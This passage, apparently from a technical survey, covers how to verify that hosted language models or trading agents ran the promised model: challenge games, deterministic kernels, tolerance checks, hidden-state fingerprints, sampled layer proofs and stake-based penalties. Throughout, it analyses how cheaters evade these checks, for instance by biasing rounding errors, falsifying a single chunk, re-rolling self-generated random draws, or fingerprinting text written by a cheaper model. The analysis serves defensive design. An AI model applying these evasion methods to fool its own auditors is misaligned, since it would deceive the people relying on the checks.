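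Conway and colleagues argued that an optimistic result could become final sooner than a proven one because proofs of large models took so long. That is no longer true for mid-sized models when the window is seven days. Attestable's prover reached 53 tokens a second in 2026, and at that speed it could prove a text of about 32 million tokens in a week.

The effect of the delay depends on what has to wait. Holding back a payment of $10,000 for seven days costs about $10 in interest at 5 per cent a year. The trading agent's bid can't wait a week, so the exchange has to act on it immediately and rely on the stake, which must stay locked until the window closes. The agent can lose its stake if a challenge succeeds, but it may not be possible to undo the trades that followed from the bid.

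Dishonest verifiers can delay a correct result by starting disputes one after another. By Conway and colleagues' formula, the delay can equal the combined length of all those disputes, so ten pointless disputes of one day each would add ten days. Systems therefore usually make challengers lock up a deposit too, which they lose if the result was correct.

The evidence must also stay available until the challenge window closes. A challenger needs the weights, the prompt and the reply, so an agent can prevent a rerun by deleting or hiding any of them.

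Chan and colleagues propose letting users accept a result within a second if attested hardware has signed it, while keeping the challenge window in case someone has broken the hardware's protection. This makes waiting for the window to close less important, but users who act early have to trust the chip. Their performance figures come from simulations.

### Why honest parties disagree

All of these games compare hashes, so they work only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers. Honest parties using ordinary GPUs often get different numbers, because floating-point results depend on the order of the additions, which can vary when GPUs divide long sums among many threads.

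How a GPU divides a sum depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the current batch. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports that two Nvidia chips, the A100 and the H100, never produced exactly the same results, although their next-token scores differed by only about 0.0000001. Even a tiny difference gives a completely different hash, so two honest parties with different chips would disagree almost from the first operator. A referee that ran the disputed operator would side with the party whose hardware added in the same order as its own, and the other party could lose its stake.

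Conway and colleagues avoid this by using integers, as SNARK systems do, because integer sums come out the same in any order. This slightly reduces accuracy. For calculations that still need floating-point numbers, opML imitates floating-point hardware with software that behaves identically on every machine.

Other developers keep the floating-point model and either force every machine to produce the same bits or let the results differ slightly.

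### Forcing every bit to match

Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps for Verde. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries in parallel while always adding the terms of each entry in the same order. Different GPUs then get identical results. The table shows how much slower RepOps is than Nvidia's standard routines.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
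|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The real overhead for a commercial server is probably higher. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and was compared with a 32-bit baseline, whereas servers normally use 16 bits or fewer. An A100 can do about 16 times as many operations a second with 16-bit numbers as with ordinary 32-bit ones. RepOps also works on only one GPU at a time, so it can't run the largest models.

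EigenAI, a system from Eigen Labs, gets identical results with much less overhead by requiring everyone to use the same model of chip and the same software versions. It also uses batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order however many requests the server is handling. In the company's tests on H100 chips, 10,000 runs matched exactly and replies took 1.8 per cent longer. The results also matched when the company varied the batch size by 20 per cent, though the load on a real server varies far more.

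Alves and colleagues found that faulty memory also caused mismatches, which stopped when they turned on error correction. A hardware fault can therefore make an honest operator look like a cheater. Requiring identical chips also limits who can challenge a result, since a rival with A100s can't check an agent that runs on H100s.

EigenAI could use bisection but settles disputes with a committee. Every member reruns the whole inference and compares the output byte by byte. The result stands if at least two-thirds of the members confirm it. Otherwise the operator loses its stake. This avoids the many rounds of bisection, but it requires one full inference per member and loses the guarantee that one honest party is enough. If more than a third of the members are dishonest, they can make an honest operator lose its stake.

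Unlike an ordinary challenger, the committee can check private requests. The operator publishes each request and reply in encrypted form. Several servers each hold part of the key and release it only to attested hardware running the approved program, so no committee member sees the text.

### Allowing each operator a small error

Yao and colleagues' TAO ("tolerance-aware optimistic" verification) allows small differences between results. It sets two limits on how far an operator's output may deviate.

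One limit on rounding error follows from the floating-point standard, under which each operation on 32-bit numbers has a relative error of at most u, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Adding n numbers takes n − 1 additions, so the error in the sum is at most about (n − 1)u times the total of their absolute values. For 4,096 numbers of about size 1, the limit is roughly 4,095 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 4,096, or about 1. This limit is very loose, because if the signs are random the sum is typically only about 64. Rounding errors also tend to cancel, so Yao and colleagues replace n − 1 with 4√(n − 1). This lowers the limit to about 0.06, which holds with a probability above 99.9 per cent.

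The other limit comes from measurements. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs using four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's outputs differed, and set the limit at three times the largest differences. For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

In a dispute, the challenger reruns the pieces of the network, picks the first one whose output breaks the measured limit, and repeats this within that piece until one operator is left. The agent loses if its output for that operator breaks the theoretical limit. If the output breaks only the measured limit, a committee reruns the operator and votes, so the outcome depends on an honest majority.

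Running Qwen3-8B with TAO's settings took only 0.3 per cent longer than running the same model in 32-bit numbers without them. As with RepOps, this comparison leaves out the time lost by giving up faster formats. In 1,000 honest runs per model, every output stayed within the measured limits.

### What a tolerance leaves to a cheater

Honest rounding errors are more or less random, but a cheater can choose errors within the limits that all push the output the same way. The cheater could then decide close calls, such as whether the trading agent bids 101 or 102. An operator still couldn't use this to hide a switch to a cheaper model, because the differences would usually be far too large.

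Yao and colleagues tested this by trying to make each model produce a different answer while staying within the limits. Under the loosest theoretical limit, they succeeded in up to 59 per cent of attempts on BERT-large. The square-root version reduced the success rate to zero for BERT-large and to at most 2.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Under the measured limits, none of their 1,250 attempts per model succeeded, even when they tripled the limits.

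The last result is less reassuring than it sounds, because few of those attempts involved close choices between tokens. Yao and colleagues chose the alternative tokens at random from broad groups. Even in the closest group for Qwen3-8B, the model's preferred token led the alternative by about 18 points on average. The attacks reduced this lead by about 0.8 points under the measured limits and about 2 points under the tripled ones. A 2-point lead makes one token about seven times as likely as another, and language models often face closer choices than that. The figures therefore suggest that a cheater could change some close choices without exceeding the limits.

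Yao and colleagues also argue that such cheating is unprofitable, because finding the right errors costs far more than the fee for the task. That may be true of a provider that earns only the fee, but the owner of a trading agent might gain much more from one altered bid.

### Comparing hidden states

VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, uses a coarser test that works on very different machines. Verifiers process the finished text in one pass, as DeepProve does. They then check whether their hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer of a model passes to the next, are close enough overall to the operator's.

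One of the statistics is the share of numbers whose exponents differ. The exponent of a floating-point number shows which powers of two it lies between, so small rounding errors rarely change it. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and an Apple M4. In honest runs, the exponents differed for at most 5 per cent of the numbers. When the operator secretly used a more coarsely quantised version of the model, they differed for 16 to 19 per cent.

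The 5 per cent limit for this statistic separates the two cases when verifiers compare full lists. But in the smallest honest sample, 3 of 64 numbers (4.7 per cent) had different exponents, and one more mismatch would have put an honest operator over the limit. The test needs larger samples, and other models and chips may need different limits.

A verifier's pass took 33 milliseconds and generating the reply took 1,278, so each verifier adds about 2.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also give figures of 1 and 0.78 per cent. Verifying would save less time relative to generating on a busy server.

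A committee then votes on the result, and an operator that loses can ask for a larger committee. The method requires most verifiers in the whole network to be honest. It also leaves a cheater more room than TAO does, because it relies on averages over many numbers. These reveal a swapped model, but a small change aimed at a single decision may barely affect them.

| System | What has to match | Reported extra cost | Which machines can check | Room for a cheater |
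|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepOps | Every bit | 58–218% for inference | Different GPUs, with 32-bit numbers | None |
| EigenAI | Every bit | 1.8% | The same GPU model and software | None |
| TAO | Each operator's output, within limits | 0.3% | The four GPU types tested | Some close decisions |
| VeriLLM | Statistics of hidden states | About 2.6% per verifier | Very different devices | Small, targeted changes |

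The overheads in the table don't include disputes. Any of these methods may be enough for a promise to run a particular model, since a swapped model is easy to detect. The systems that reproduce outputs bit for bit are safer for a promise about an exact bid, and EigenAI adds much less overhead than RepOps if all the parties can use the same chip.

### Proving only the disputed step

The referee can ask for a SNARK of the disputed step instead of carrying it out. Checking the proof takes little work even if the step is large, so the search can stop earlier. Conway and colleagues calculate that if a prover can handle 1,024 instructions at once, a dispute over 2^20 instructions takes 10 rounds instead of 20. If the parties also exchange 31 intermediate hashes in each round instead of one, each round narrows the dispute by a factor of 32, and two rounds are enough.

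Existing designs use proofs this way. In opML, a proof shows that the parties have moved the disputed operator correctly from the first game to the second, because the smart contract can't practically check this directly. In TAO, the agent must prove that the output of the last operator lies within the theoretical limit. VeriLLM lets a single honest verifier overrule a dishonest committee by proving that a result is wrong.

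A proof of one operator is much easier to produce than a proof of the whole network. It also reveals less, since a zero-knowledge proof can hide the weights and intermediate values that the referee would otherwise need. But the parties must first find the disputed operator, and the challenger needs a copy of the model to do that.

Alternatively, the agent could skip the game and prove the whole inference whenever someone challenges it. With zkLLM's 249-fold overhead for LLaMA-2-7B, the average overhead is only about 2.5 per cent if challengers dispute one result in 10,000, but 249 per cent if they dispute one in 100. Whoever makes a false challenge should therefore pay for the proof.

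Producing a proof on demand works best if the agent already serves an integer model, the only version a SNARK covers. It doesn't shorten the challenge window, since someone still needs time to notice a suspicious result and ask for the proof.

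## Checking a random sample

Proving results on demand deters cheating only if someone asks for the proofs, and a false result often looks as plausible as a true one. A client who doesn't know which results to suspect can check a random sample.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose a fraction f of an agent's results is false, and a check exposes a false result with probability d. A check on a random result then catches the agent with probability fd. If the choices are independent, n checks all miss with probability (1 − fd)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catch is

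1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10 per cent of requests and a weak check that exposes only 1 per cent of the false replies. Each random check then has a probability fd of 0.001 of catching the provider, so a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 checks. With a perfect check, 29 would be enough. The total number of requests doesn't appear in the formula, so about 3,000 weak checks are enough whether the provider answers a hundred thousand requests or a billion.

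A random sample can show that false results are rare, but it can easily miss a single false result that accounts for most of the harm. For example, the agent from the first section can gain 2,000 by defecting on one deal in a thousand. If it defects only on that deal, checking 100 of the 1,000 deals has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and a 95 per cent chance would take 950 checks.

### Contesting a few predictions

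In 2022 Kang and colleagues designed a way for a customer to buy predictions without paying for a proof of each one. The customer buys predictions in rounds of K, and each proof costs Z.

1. The customer puts 2KZ in escrow, and the provider puts in at least as much.
2. The customer sends the inputs and posts their hashes. The provider returns predictions without proofs, and the customer posts a hash of the inputs and predictions together.
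3. Until the round ends, the customer may contest any of the predictions.
4. The provider has to prove the contested predictions. If it fails, the customer gets the provider's whole escrow. If it succeeds, the customer pays 2Z for each one.

With 1,000 predictions and a proof cost of 17 cents, the figure for the smallest MobileNet, each side locks up $340. Contesting 20 honest predictions costs the customer $6.80. The provider spends half of that on the proofs and keeps the rest, so a customer who harasses an honest provider loses money. If 5 per cent of the predictions were false, 20 random contests would have a 64 per cent chance of exposing the provider.

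Kang and colleagues ask for 72 proofs to show that at most 5 per cent of predictions are false, and 366 to show that at most 1 per cent are. The formula gives 59 and 299 for 95 per cent certainty. Their numbers are higher because their statistical method amounts to about 97.5 per cent certainty. If each proof cost as much as one for the small MobileNet, 366 proofs would add 4 per cent to what Google's image-recognition service charged for a million predictions.

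Customers can also use proofs to test how good a hidden model is, which a proof of one inference can't show. The provider commits to the weights and the customer to a set of test examples. The provider then proves that the model with those weights produced its answers to the examples. Measuring accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 600 proofs, or about $100. Getting within 1 point takes nearly 15,000 proofs, or $2,495.

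### Auditing a floating-point service

The contest works for integer models, where a prediction is either exactly right or wrong. Guo and colleagues wanted to audit ordinary floating-point services without seeing the model. Replies from these services vary slightly even when the provider is honest.

The provider first publishes a hash of a full-precision reference model. When it answers a request, it records the scores behind each choice of token, or just the list of top candidates, and sends a commitment to this record with the reply. The record takes about 1 KB of storage per token even for the largest open models. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and reveals itself once it has the reply. The provider must then run the reference model on the same tokens and prove how far the model's scores were from the recorded ones.

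An auditor can measure the distance between two runs by comparing the probabilities they give to candidate tokens at each step. If one run gives two tokens 70 and 30 per cent and the other gives them 60 and 40, the distance is 0.1. Rounding differences between honest runs rarely produce a gap that large. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its steps exceed a set distance.

| Promised model | What actually ran | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Replies flagged |
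|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | The promised model, 16-bit | 0.017% | None |
| | The same model, 8-bit | 1.7% | 5–10% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 11% | 42–99% |
| Qwen3-32B | The promised model, 16-bit | 0.17% | None |
| | The same model, 8-bit | 4.8% | 1–4% |
| | Qwen3-14B | 28% | 96–97% |

The ranges cover three sets of test questions. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, an auditor needs about 70 audits for a 95 per cent chance of a flag at the lowest detection rate for a swapped model, and about 2,300 at the lowest rate for 8-bit arithmetic.

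But one flag may not be enough to show that a provider cheated. Guo and colleagues put the rate of false flags below one in 100,000, extrapolating from tests of only a few thousand replies. At that rate, 3,000 audits a day would flag an honest provider about once a month. The researchers therefore tolerate up to three flags a day and reject the provider at four. In their 3,000-audit example, a cheating provider gets three flags a day on average but reaches four on only about 35 per cent of days, so reaching a 95 per cent chance of catching it takes a week instead of a day.

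Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe an auditor that detects providers billing for too many tokens, for example by reporting "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one. The number of checks is not fixed in advance. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each reply by 1 + λE, where E is the number of reported tokens beyond what the model would be expected to use for that text, and λ is a small weight. If the provider is honest, the expected score never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the provider adds one token per reply and λ is 0.1, the score grows by about 10 per cent each time and passes 20 after 32 replies. In experiments, the auditor caught dishonest providers within about 70 replies. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities,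 which a provider with a secret model may refuse to share.

In *IMMACULATE*, recording and committing slowed the service by 0.3 to 1 per cent. The prototype audits by running the reference model inside an enclave on an ordinary processor, which takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference. It produces no cryptographic proof, so it requires trust in the chip. Running 3,000 such audits would add less than 1 per cent to a day's inference time for a provider with 300 million daily requests, but would take at least 120 times as long as a trading agent's 10,000 daily bids.

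Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save computation or to overbill, and they exclude attacks that require it to do more computation. That assumption doesn't cover a trading agent's owner who alters a bid to profit from the trade.

### Sampling the layers of a single run

A verifier can also sample within a run. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which work as follows.

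1. The provider runs an integer model, cuts the run into chunks of about half a layer each, and commits to the values at every boundary. Neighbouring chunks share one commitment, as in zkComposer.
2. A random draw selects some of the chunks.
3. The provider proves the selected chunks with SNARK techniques taken from DeepProve. It also always proves the chunk that reads the prompt and the chunk that picks the reply.
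4. The verifier checks these proofs and confirms that the committed boundaries fit together.

Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, which Lim and Yong divided into 163 chunks. They drew three at random and proved those plus the first and last. Committing and proving took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 TB of memory. Verification took 46 seconds and did not require the model's weights. No proof system discussed so far has produced even a partial proof for a larger model. However, they did this only once, with room for only eight tokens, and the 1,259 seconds exclude the integer run itself, which took 13.5 hours on a single thread.

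The draw selects three of the 161 chunks between the ends. If exactly one of the 161 is false, there is a 3/161 chance, or 1.9 per cent, that the provider has to prove it and is caught. If the provider keeps cheating the same way, 37 independent audits have a 50 per cent chance of catching it at least once, and 160 have a 95 per cent chance.

A provider that swaps in another model makes nearly every chunk false, so almost any draw exposes it. The trading agent's owner could instead change the values at one boundary in the middle of the run and compute everything after it honestly. That can produce a different bid while making only one chunk false, and that chunk has a 98 per cent chance of not being drawn.

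Lim and Yong measured the cost of larger draws on a single run of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 47 chunks.

| Chunks drawn | Chunks proved | Time to commit and prove | Proof size | Chance of covering one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 63 s | 0.07 MB | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 159 s | 1.3 MB | 4.4% |
| 5 | 7 | 277 s | 1.8 MB | 11.1% |
| 10 | 12 | 325 s | 5.1 MB | 22.2% |
| 45 | 47 | 1,256 s | 26 MB | 100% |

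On these figures, small samples are a poor defence against a single false chunk. Proving one reply in nine in full would also check that chunk 11.1 per cent of the time, and would take about 140 seconds per reply on average instead of 277. Sampling chunks works better against a provider that falsifies many of them in a few replies, because every reply is partly checked.

Packing several requests into one run further reduces the proving time per request. The weights account for most of the proving work, so extra tokens add little. Lim and Yong put twelve short requests side by side and blocked each from influencing the others. One proof for all twelve took 181.9 seconds, or 15 seconds per request, compared with 99 seconds for a request proved alone. But the twelve requests share one draw. If that draw misses a false chunk, the chunk goes unchecked for all twelve, so the batch counts as one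 audit. Placing a request later in the batch can also change its reply slightly, because the model takes each token's position into account.

### Who makes the draw, and when

The chunks to be checked must be drawn after the provider has made its commitments, because a provider that knew the draw beforehand would compute those chunks honestly and cheat elsewhere. The draw must also come from a source outside the provider. In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover generates random values by hashing its own commitments. This is safe for an ordinary SNARK because each attempt at a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. In the 70B run, however, 98 per cent of draws miss a single false chunk, so a provider using this method could change a commitment after an unlucky draw and soon get a draw that missed the false chunk.

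Lim and Yong tried this attack on GPT-2 with two false chunks out of 25. The cheat needed an average of 1.64 attempts to succeed when five chunks were sampled and 3 when ten were sampled. Each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds, since the cheat only had to redo one commitment rather than repeat the run.

To prevent this, someone else has to record the provider's commitments before the draw. The auditor then sends a fresh random number, or both sides use a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes random numbers at fixed times. The record must hold only one set of commitments per request, and the parties must agree in advance which beacon value to use. Otherwise the provider could register several versions of a bid and submit the one with a favourable draw. Lim and Yong's software accepts an outside random number, but their timed runs used hashes, and they haven't built the recording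 service.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a lighter check that follows the same order. The provider first publishes a commitment to a summary of the model's internal features at each token, and the verifier then names the positions it wants to see. A provider that answered users with a cheaper model therefore can't wait for an audit and then produce the summary from the model it promised.

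### How closely the integer model follows the original

The proofs in *Seal, Then Sample*, like those of other SNARK systems, cover an integer version of the model. Lim and Yong found that the integer TinyLlama picked the same next token as the floating-point original at 84.8 to 84.9 per cent of 334,705 positions in a standard collection of Wikipedia text, depending on how the developers had set the scales. The integer model was slightly less accurate, predicting the actual next token 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50.5 per cent for the original.

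The gap was far larger at first, and the integer model wrote nonsense, because the software stored the running state that each layer reads and updates in only 12 bits. Using about 24 bits for that state raised agreement on a small set of prompts from 16 per cent to about 90 per cent.

These measurements show how much Song's objection matters in practice. A provider that serves the original TinyLlama and tries to prove its replies with the integer version would fail on about one token in seven, even if it were honest. In a test with 16 prompts, the two versions produced the same eight-token continuation for fewer than a third of the prompts. The trading agent's owner can avoid the problem by serving the integer model, but then has to accept that model's bids. Better quantisation may narrow the gap between the versions. Lim and Yong didn't measure this gap for the 70B model.

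### Fingerprints of the hidden state

Checks that compare numbers within a tolerance take much less computation than proofs and work on ordinary floating-point models. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider keeps the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden state once every 32 tokens. Large values change little across different hardware, while values near zero can change completely when additions happen in a different order. The provider stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the values with their positions.

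The verifier runs the promised model once over the finished text and compares its values with the provider's. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs on different chips and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Secretly adding an instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false positives or false negatives in these tests. Computing the fingerprint takes the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check takes the verifier 81 milliseconds on a 13-billion-parameter model.

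They report that 8-bit and 16-bit runs are hard to tell apart unless the machines match. A more serious problem for a trading agent is that the fingerprint doesn't depend on how the words were chosen. A provider can use a small model to write the reply, run the promised model over it once, and submit a perfect fingerprint. The agent's owner could also type a bid and fingerprint it the same way.

### Replaying the random choices

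*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) also checks the choice of tokens. Language models usually pick tokens by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they generate the same noise, and the verifier can work out which token the provider should have picked.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.30 for "101" and 5.25 for "102". If the provider reported "102", the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between honest parties.

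This test adds no work for the provider, and the verifier again needs only one pass over the finished text. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly distinguish a model secretly reduced to 4 bits from the promised 16-bit model, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or less. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's stored record of earlier tokens. For one model run on a mixture of chips, the basic test missed a small change in the amount of randomness, but it caught the change when both sides used the same setup. Such a test can also reveal honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

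A second version compares a compressed copy of the hidden state instead of the tokens. It detected the 4-bit model from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC, but it also does not check how the provider picked the tokens.

For a promise about one bid, the seed matters most because it rules out bids that M would clearly not have made. It does not settle close cases, such as the choice between 101 and 102 above. The test also caps very large gaps before averaging, so an auditor who cares about single bids should look at each gap separately. As before, the owner must not choose the seed.

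### Spot checks on committed values

The verifier can avoid running the whole model if the provider commits to all the intermediate values. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the verifier picks a random path from an output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its value and the values that feed into it, and the verifier checks the arithmetic. If an output is wrong, either its own arithmetic is wrong or one of its inputs is, so at least one path back to the input contains an arithmetic error.

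A random path may easily miss a small fault, though. If a provider falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096 and computes the rest honestly, a path that picks each neuron with equal probability has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting the false one. It would take about 12,000 paths to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A few paths would be enough to detect a swapped model, because it has faults almost everywhere.

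*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) concentrates checks on the layers where tampering is most likely to change the output. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the commitment and the opened values added 0.97 per cent to the provider's time, and verification took 0.12 per cent of the inference time. The system detected attacks, including noise in the weights and small changes to the prompt, with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for TOPLOC.

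A provider that knows which layers the verifier prefers can cheat in the others. Baser and colleagues therefore add some random choices after the commitment, so that every layer has some chance of being checked. Suppose that chance is a quarter and the verifier samples 20 values from the layer. It then finds a wrong value 22 per cent of the time if a tenth of the layer's values are wrong, but only 0.1 per cent of the time if one in 5,000 is wrong. The 96 per cent accuracy therefore depends on which attacks Baser and colleagues chose.

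| Check | Extra work for the provider | Work for the verifier | Reported accuracy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token | One pass over the text | No errors in its developers' tests, 83% accuracy in tests by Baser and colleagues | It doesn't matter who chose the tokens |
| DiFR, tokens | None | One pass over the text | Near-perfect for a 4-bit model after 300 tokens | Shared seed and similar machines |
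| DiFR, hidden state | A short fingerprint | One pass over the text | Near-perfect for a 4-bit model after 2 tokens | It doesn't matter who chose the tokens |
| TensorCommitments | 0.97% | 0.12% of inference time | 96% | Many values are wrong, and the draw follows the commitment |

The verifier needs M's weights for every check in the table. An owner who keeps them secret could use Lim and Yong's proofs, which a verifier can check without the weights. But those proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so someone who collects enough proofs may gradually learn the weights.

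## How large the penalty must be

A random check deters cheating only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. The size needed depends on the audit rate and on whether the agent will get another chance to cheat.

### Comparing two payoffs

Suppose a provider earns a fee r for each reply. If it runs the promised model, it earns r. If it runs a cheaper one, it earns r + Δ, but with probability c an auditor checks the reply and the smart contract takes a fraction α of the stake S. On average, cheating therefore earns r + Δ − cαS, so honesty pays at least as well when

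cαS ≥ Δ.

Suppose the fee for a reply is 1 cent and using a cheaper model saves a quarter of it. If the auditor checks one reply in a hundred and a failed audit takes 20 per cent of the stake, the average penalty for each reply from the cheaper model is 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent, of the stake. This equals the 0.25-cent saving when the stake is $1.25, or 125 times the fee.

The economist Gary Becker built a theory of punishment on this comparison in 1968. In his model, an offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment and the chance of receiving it, so a large fine that few offenders pay can deter as well as a small fine that most of them pay. Fining people costs little compared with catching them, which favours rare checks and heavy penalties.

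### What honest agents lose to false alarms

Heavy penalties are harder to defend when audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit exposes a cheat with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest provider with probability e. Honesty now earns r − ceαS and cheating earns r + Δ − cdαS, so the condition becomes

c(d − e)αS ≥ Δ.

With the smallest stake that satisfies the condition, an honest provider loses an average of eΔ/(d − e) per reply, which depends on neither the audit rate nor the stake. Becker's rare checks and heavy penalties therefore don't change this average, but they concentrate it in a few large losses.

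The lowest detection rate that Guo and colleagues measured was 1 per cent, and their upper estimate for false alarms was one in 100,000. At those rates, an honest provider loses about a thousandth of Δ per reply on average. If the false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, it would lose a ninth of Δ. If honest and dishonest replies failed the check equally often, no stake would deter anyone.

The average also leaves out the risk of ruin. If an honest provider answers a million requests and 1 per cent are audited, it faces 10,000 audits. At one false alarm per 1,000 audits, it can expect ten false alarms. If each one takes 20 per cent of the remaining stake, the provider keeps about 11 per cent of what it started with. If a failed audit takes the whole stake, the first false alarm puts the provider out of business.

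### Penalties that shrink

The condition so far applies to each reply as a separate decision. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, ask what changes when the same stake backs a long series of replies. They study services such as EigenAI and VeriLLM that rely on restaking, in which money already staked on the Ethereum blockchain also backs promises made elsewhere.

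When a failed audit takes only a fraction α of the stake, each penalty is smaller than the last, but the gain from cheating stays the same. With a stake of 100 and α = 0.5, the first failed audit costs 50, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

Suppose the provider cheats in every round. On average, its stake shrinks by a factor of 1 − cα per round, so the average penalty is cαS in the first round, cαS(1 − cα) in the second, cαS(1 − cα)² in the third, and so on. Later rounds count for less, because the provider may have left by then. Let δ be today's value of one unit earned in the next round, which mostly reflects the chance that the provider will still be there to earn it. The two series add up to

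total gain = Δ / (1 − δ),

total penalty = cαS / (1 − δ(1 − cα)).

Honesty pays at least as well when the total penalty is no smaller than the total gain. The denominator of the penalty equals (1 − δ) + δcα, so multiplying both sides by it gives

cαS ≥ Δ(1 + δcα / (1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.95, c = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the fraction is 0.95 × 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.038. The average penalty must therefore be 1.038 times the gain, and the stake in the example rises from 125 fees to about 130.

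Dividing by cα gives a version that is easier to interpret:

S ≥ Δ/(cα) + δΔ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the stake from the one-round condition. The second is the value of everything the provider could gain by cheating in later rounds. This second term grows without limit as δ approaches 1, because a provider that stays forever can keep collecting Δ, while its total penalties can never exceed S.

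| δ | Average stay, in rounds | Multiplier | Stake needed, in fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.038 | 130 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1.098 | 137 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.198 | 150 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 1.398 | 175 |

False alarms make this worse. An honest provider with a stake of 130 fees has 104 left after one mistaken penalty. Its average penalty for cheating is then 0.21 fees, less than the 0.25 it would still gain, so it would do better to cheat.

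### How exposed are deployed services?

Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider could raise its income by 5.4 to 8.2 per cent by cheating on EigenAI, by 2.6 to 3.9 per cent on VeriLLM, and by 1.5 to 2.5 per cent on Sertn, a similar service. All three pass the one-round test. But these percentages do not follow from the paper's other numbers.

The formula behind them assumes that the one-round condition only just holds. In that case, the extra income as a share of honest income is

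(Δ/r) × δcα / (1 − δ + δcα).

This comes to 0.9 per cent if δ = 0.95, cheating saves a quarter of the fee, and the other values are those Shang and colleagues use for EigenAI (c = 0.01 and α = 0.2). It rises to 1.5 per cent with the largest saving they consider, 40 per cent of the fee. An equivalent formula in terms of the stake gives 7.3 per cent for a stake of 1,000 fees, which is close to the middle of their range. But with a stake that large, the one-round condition only just holds if cheating saves twice the fee.

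They put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee, which is at least eight times what the one-round condition requires. Stakes that large also easily meet the stronger condition, at least if one round means one request.

The paper uses inconsistent units, measuring the fee, the saving and the audit rate per request but the discount factor δ per day. Shang and colleagues estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of operators leave each day and that locking up capital costs at most 0.02 per cent a day. These rates give a δ of 0.985 to 0.995, not the 0.92 to 0.98 they state, so providers are more patient than they assume and the multiplier is between 1.13 and 1.40.

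The penalty needed depends heavily on how many requests a provider handles. Suppose a busy provider will answer a million requests before it leaves and can save a quarter of the fee on each by cheating. Cheating on all of them gains it 250,000 fees. If the most it can lose is a stake of 10,000 fees, it still profits after losing the stake, even though the stake is far larger than the gain from cheating on any one request.

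Expelling any provider whose stake falls below a minimum would help in this case. Shang and colleagues conclude that expulsion barely matters, because a cheat takes 1,000 to 10,000 rounds to reach the minimum. That would take years if each round is a day, but a busy provider can handle that many requests in an afternoon. If the minimum is 10 per cent of the original stake, a cheat is expelled after 11 failed audits, or about 1,100 requests. By then, a cheat that staked 1,000 fees has gained 275 fees and lost 914 from its stake.

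The model also lets a provider keep operating with a reduced stake. If the rules suspended the provider until it restored its stake, every penalty would be as large as the first, and the one-round condition would be enough. Clients in the model also send just as many requests to a provider that keeps failing audits, although anyone can see the penalties on a public blockchain.

### Closing the gap

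Taking the whole stake closes the gap without further rules. Suppose cS = Δ, so that the one-round condition only just holds, and a provider cheats until its first failed audit. It earns r per round on average, as an honest provider does, but loses all its business after the failure. With c = 0.01 and δ = 0.95, it earns 16.8r in total, compared with 20r for an honest provider. The stake needed also falls from 130 fees to 25. Shang and colleagues explain that services avoid taking the whole stake because audits of language models sometimes accuse honest providers.

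They propose to keep partial slashing and make the rules depend on a provider's record:

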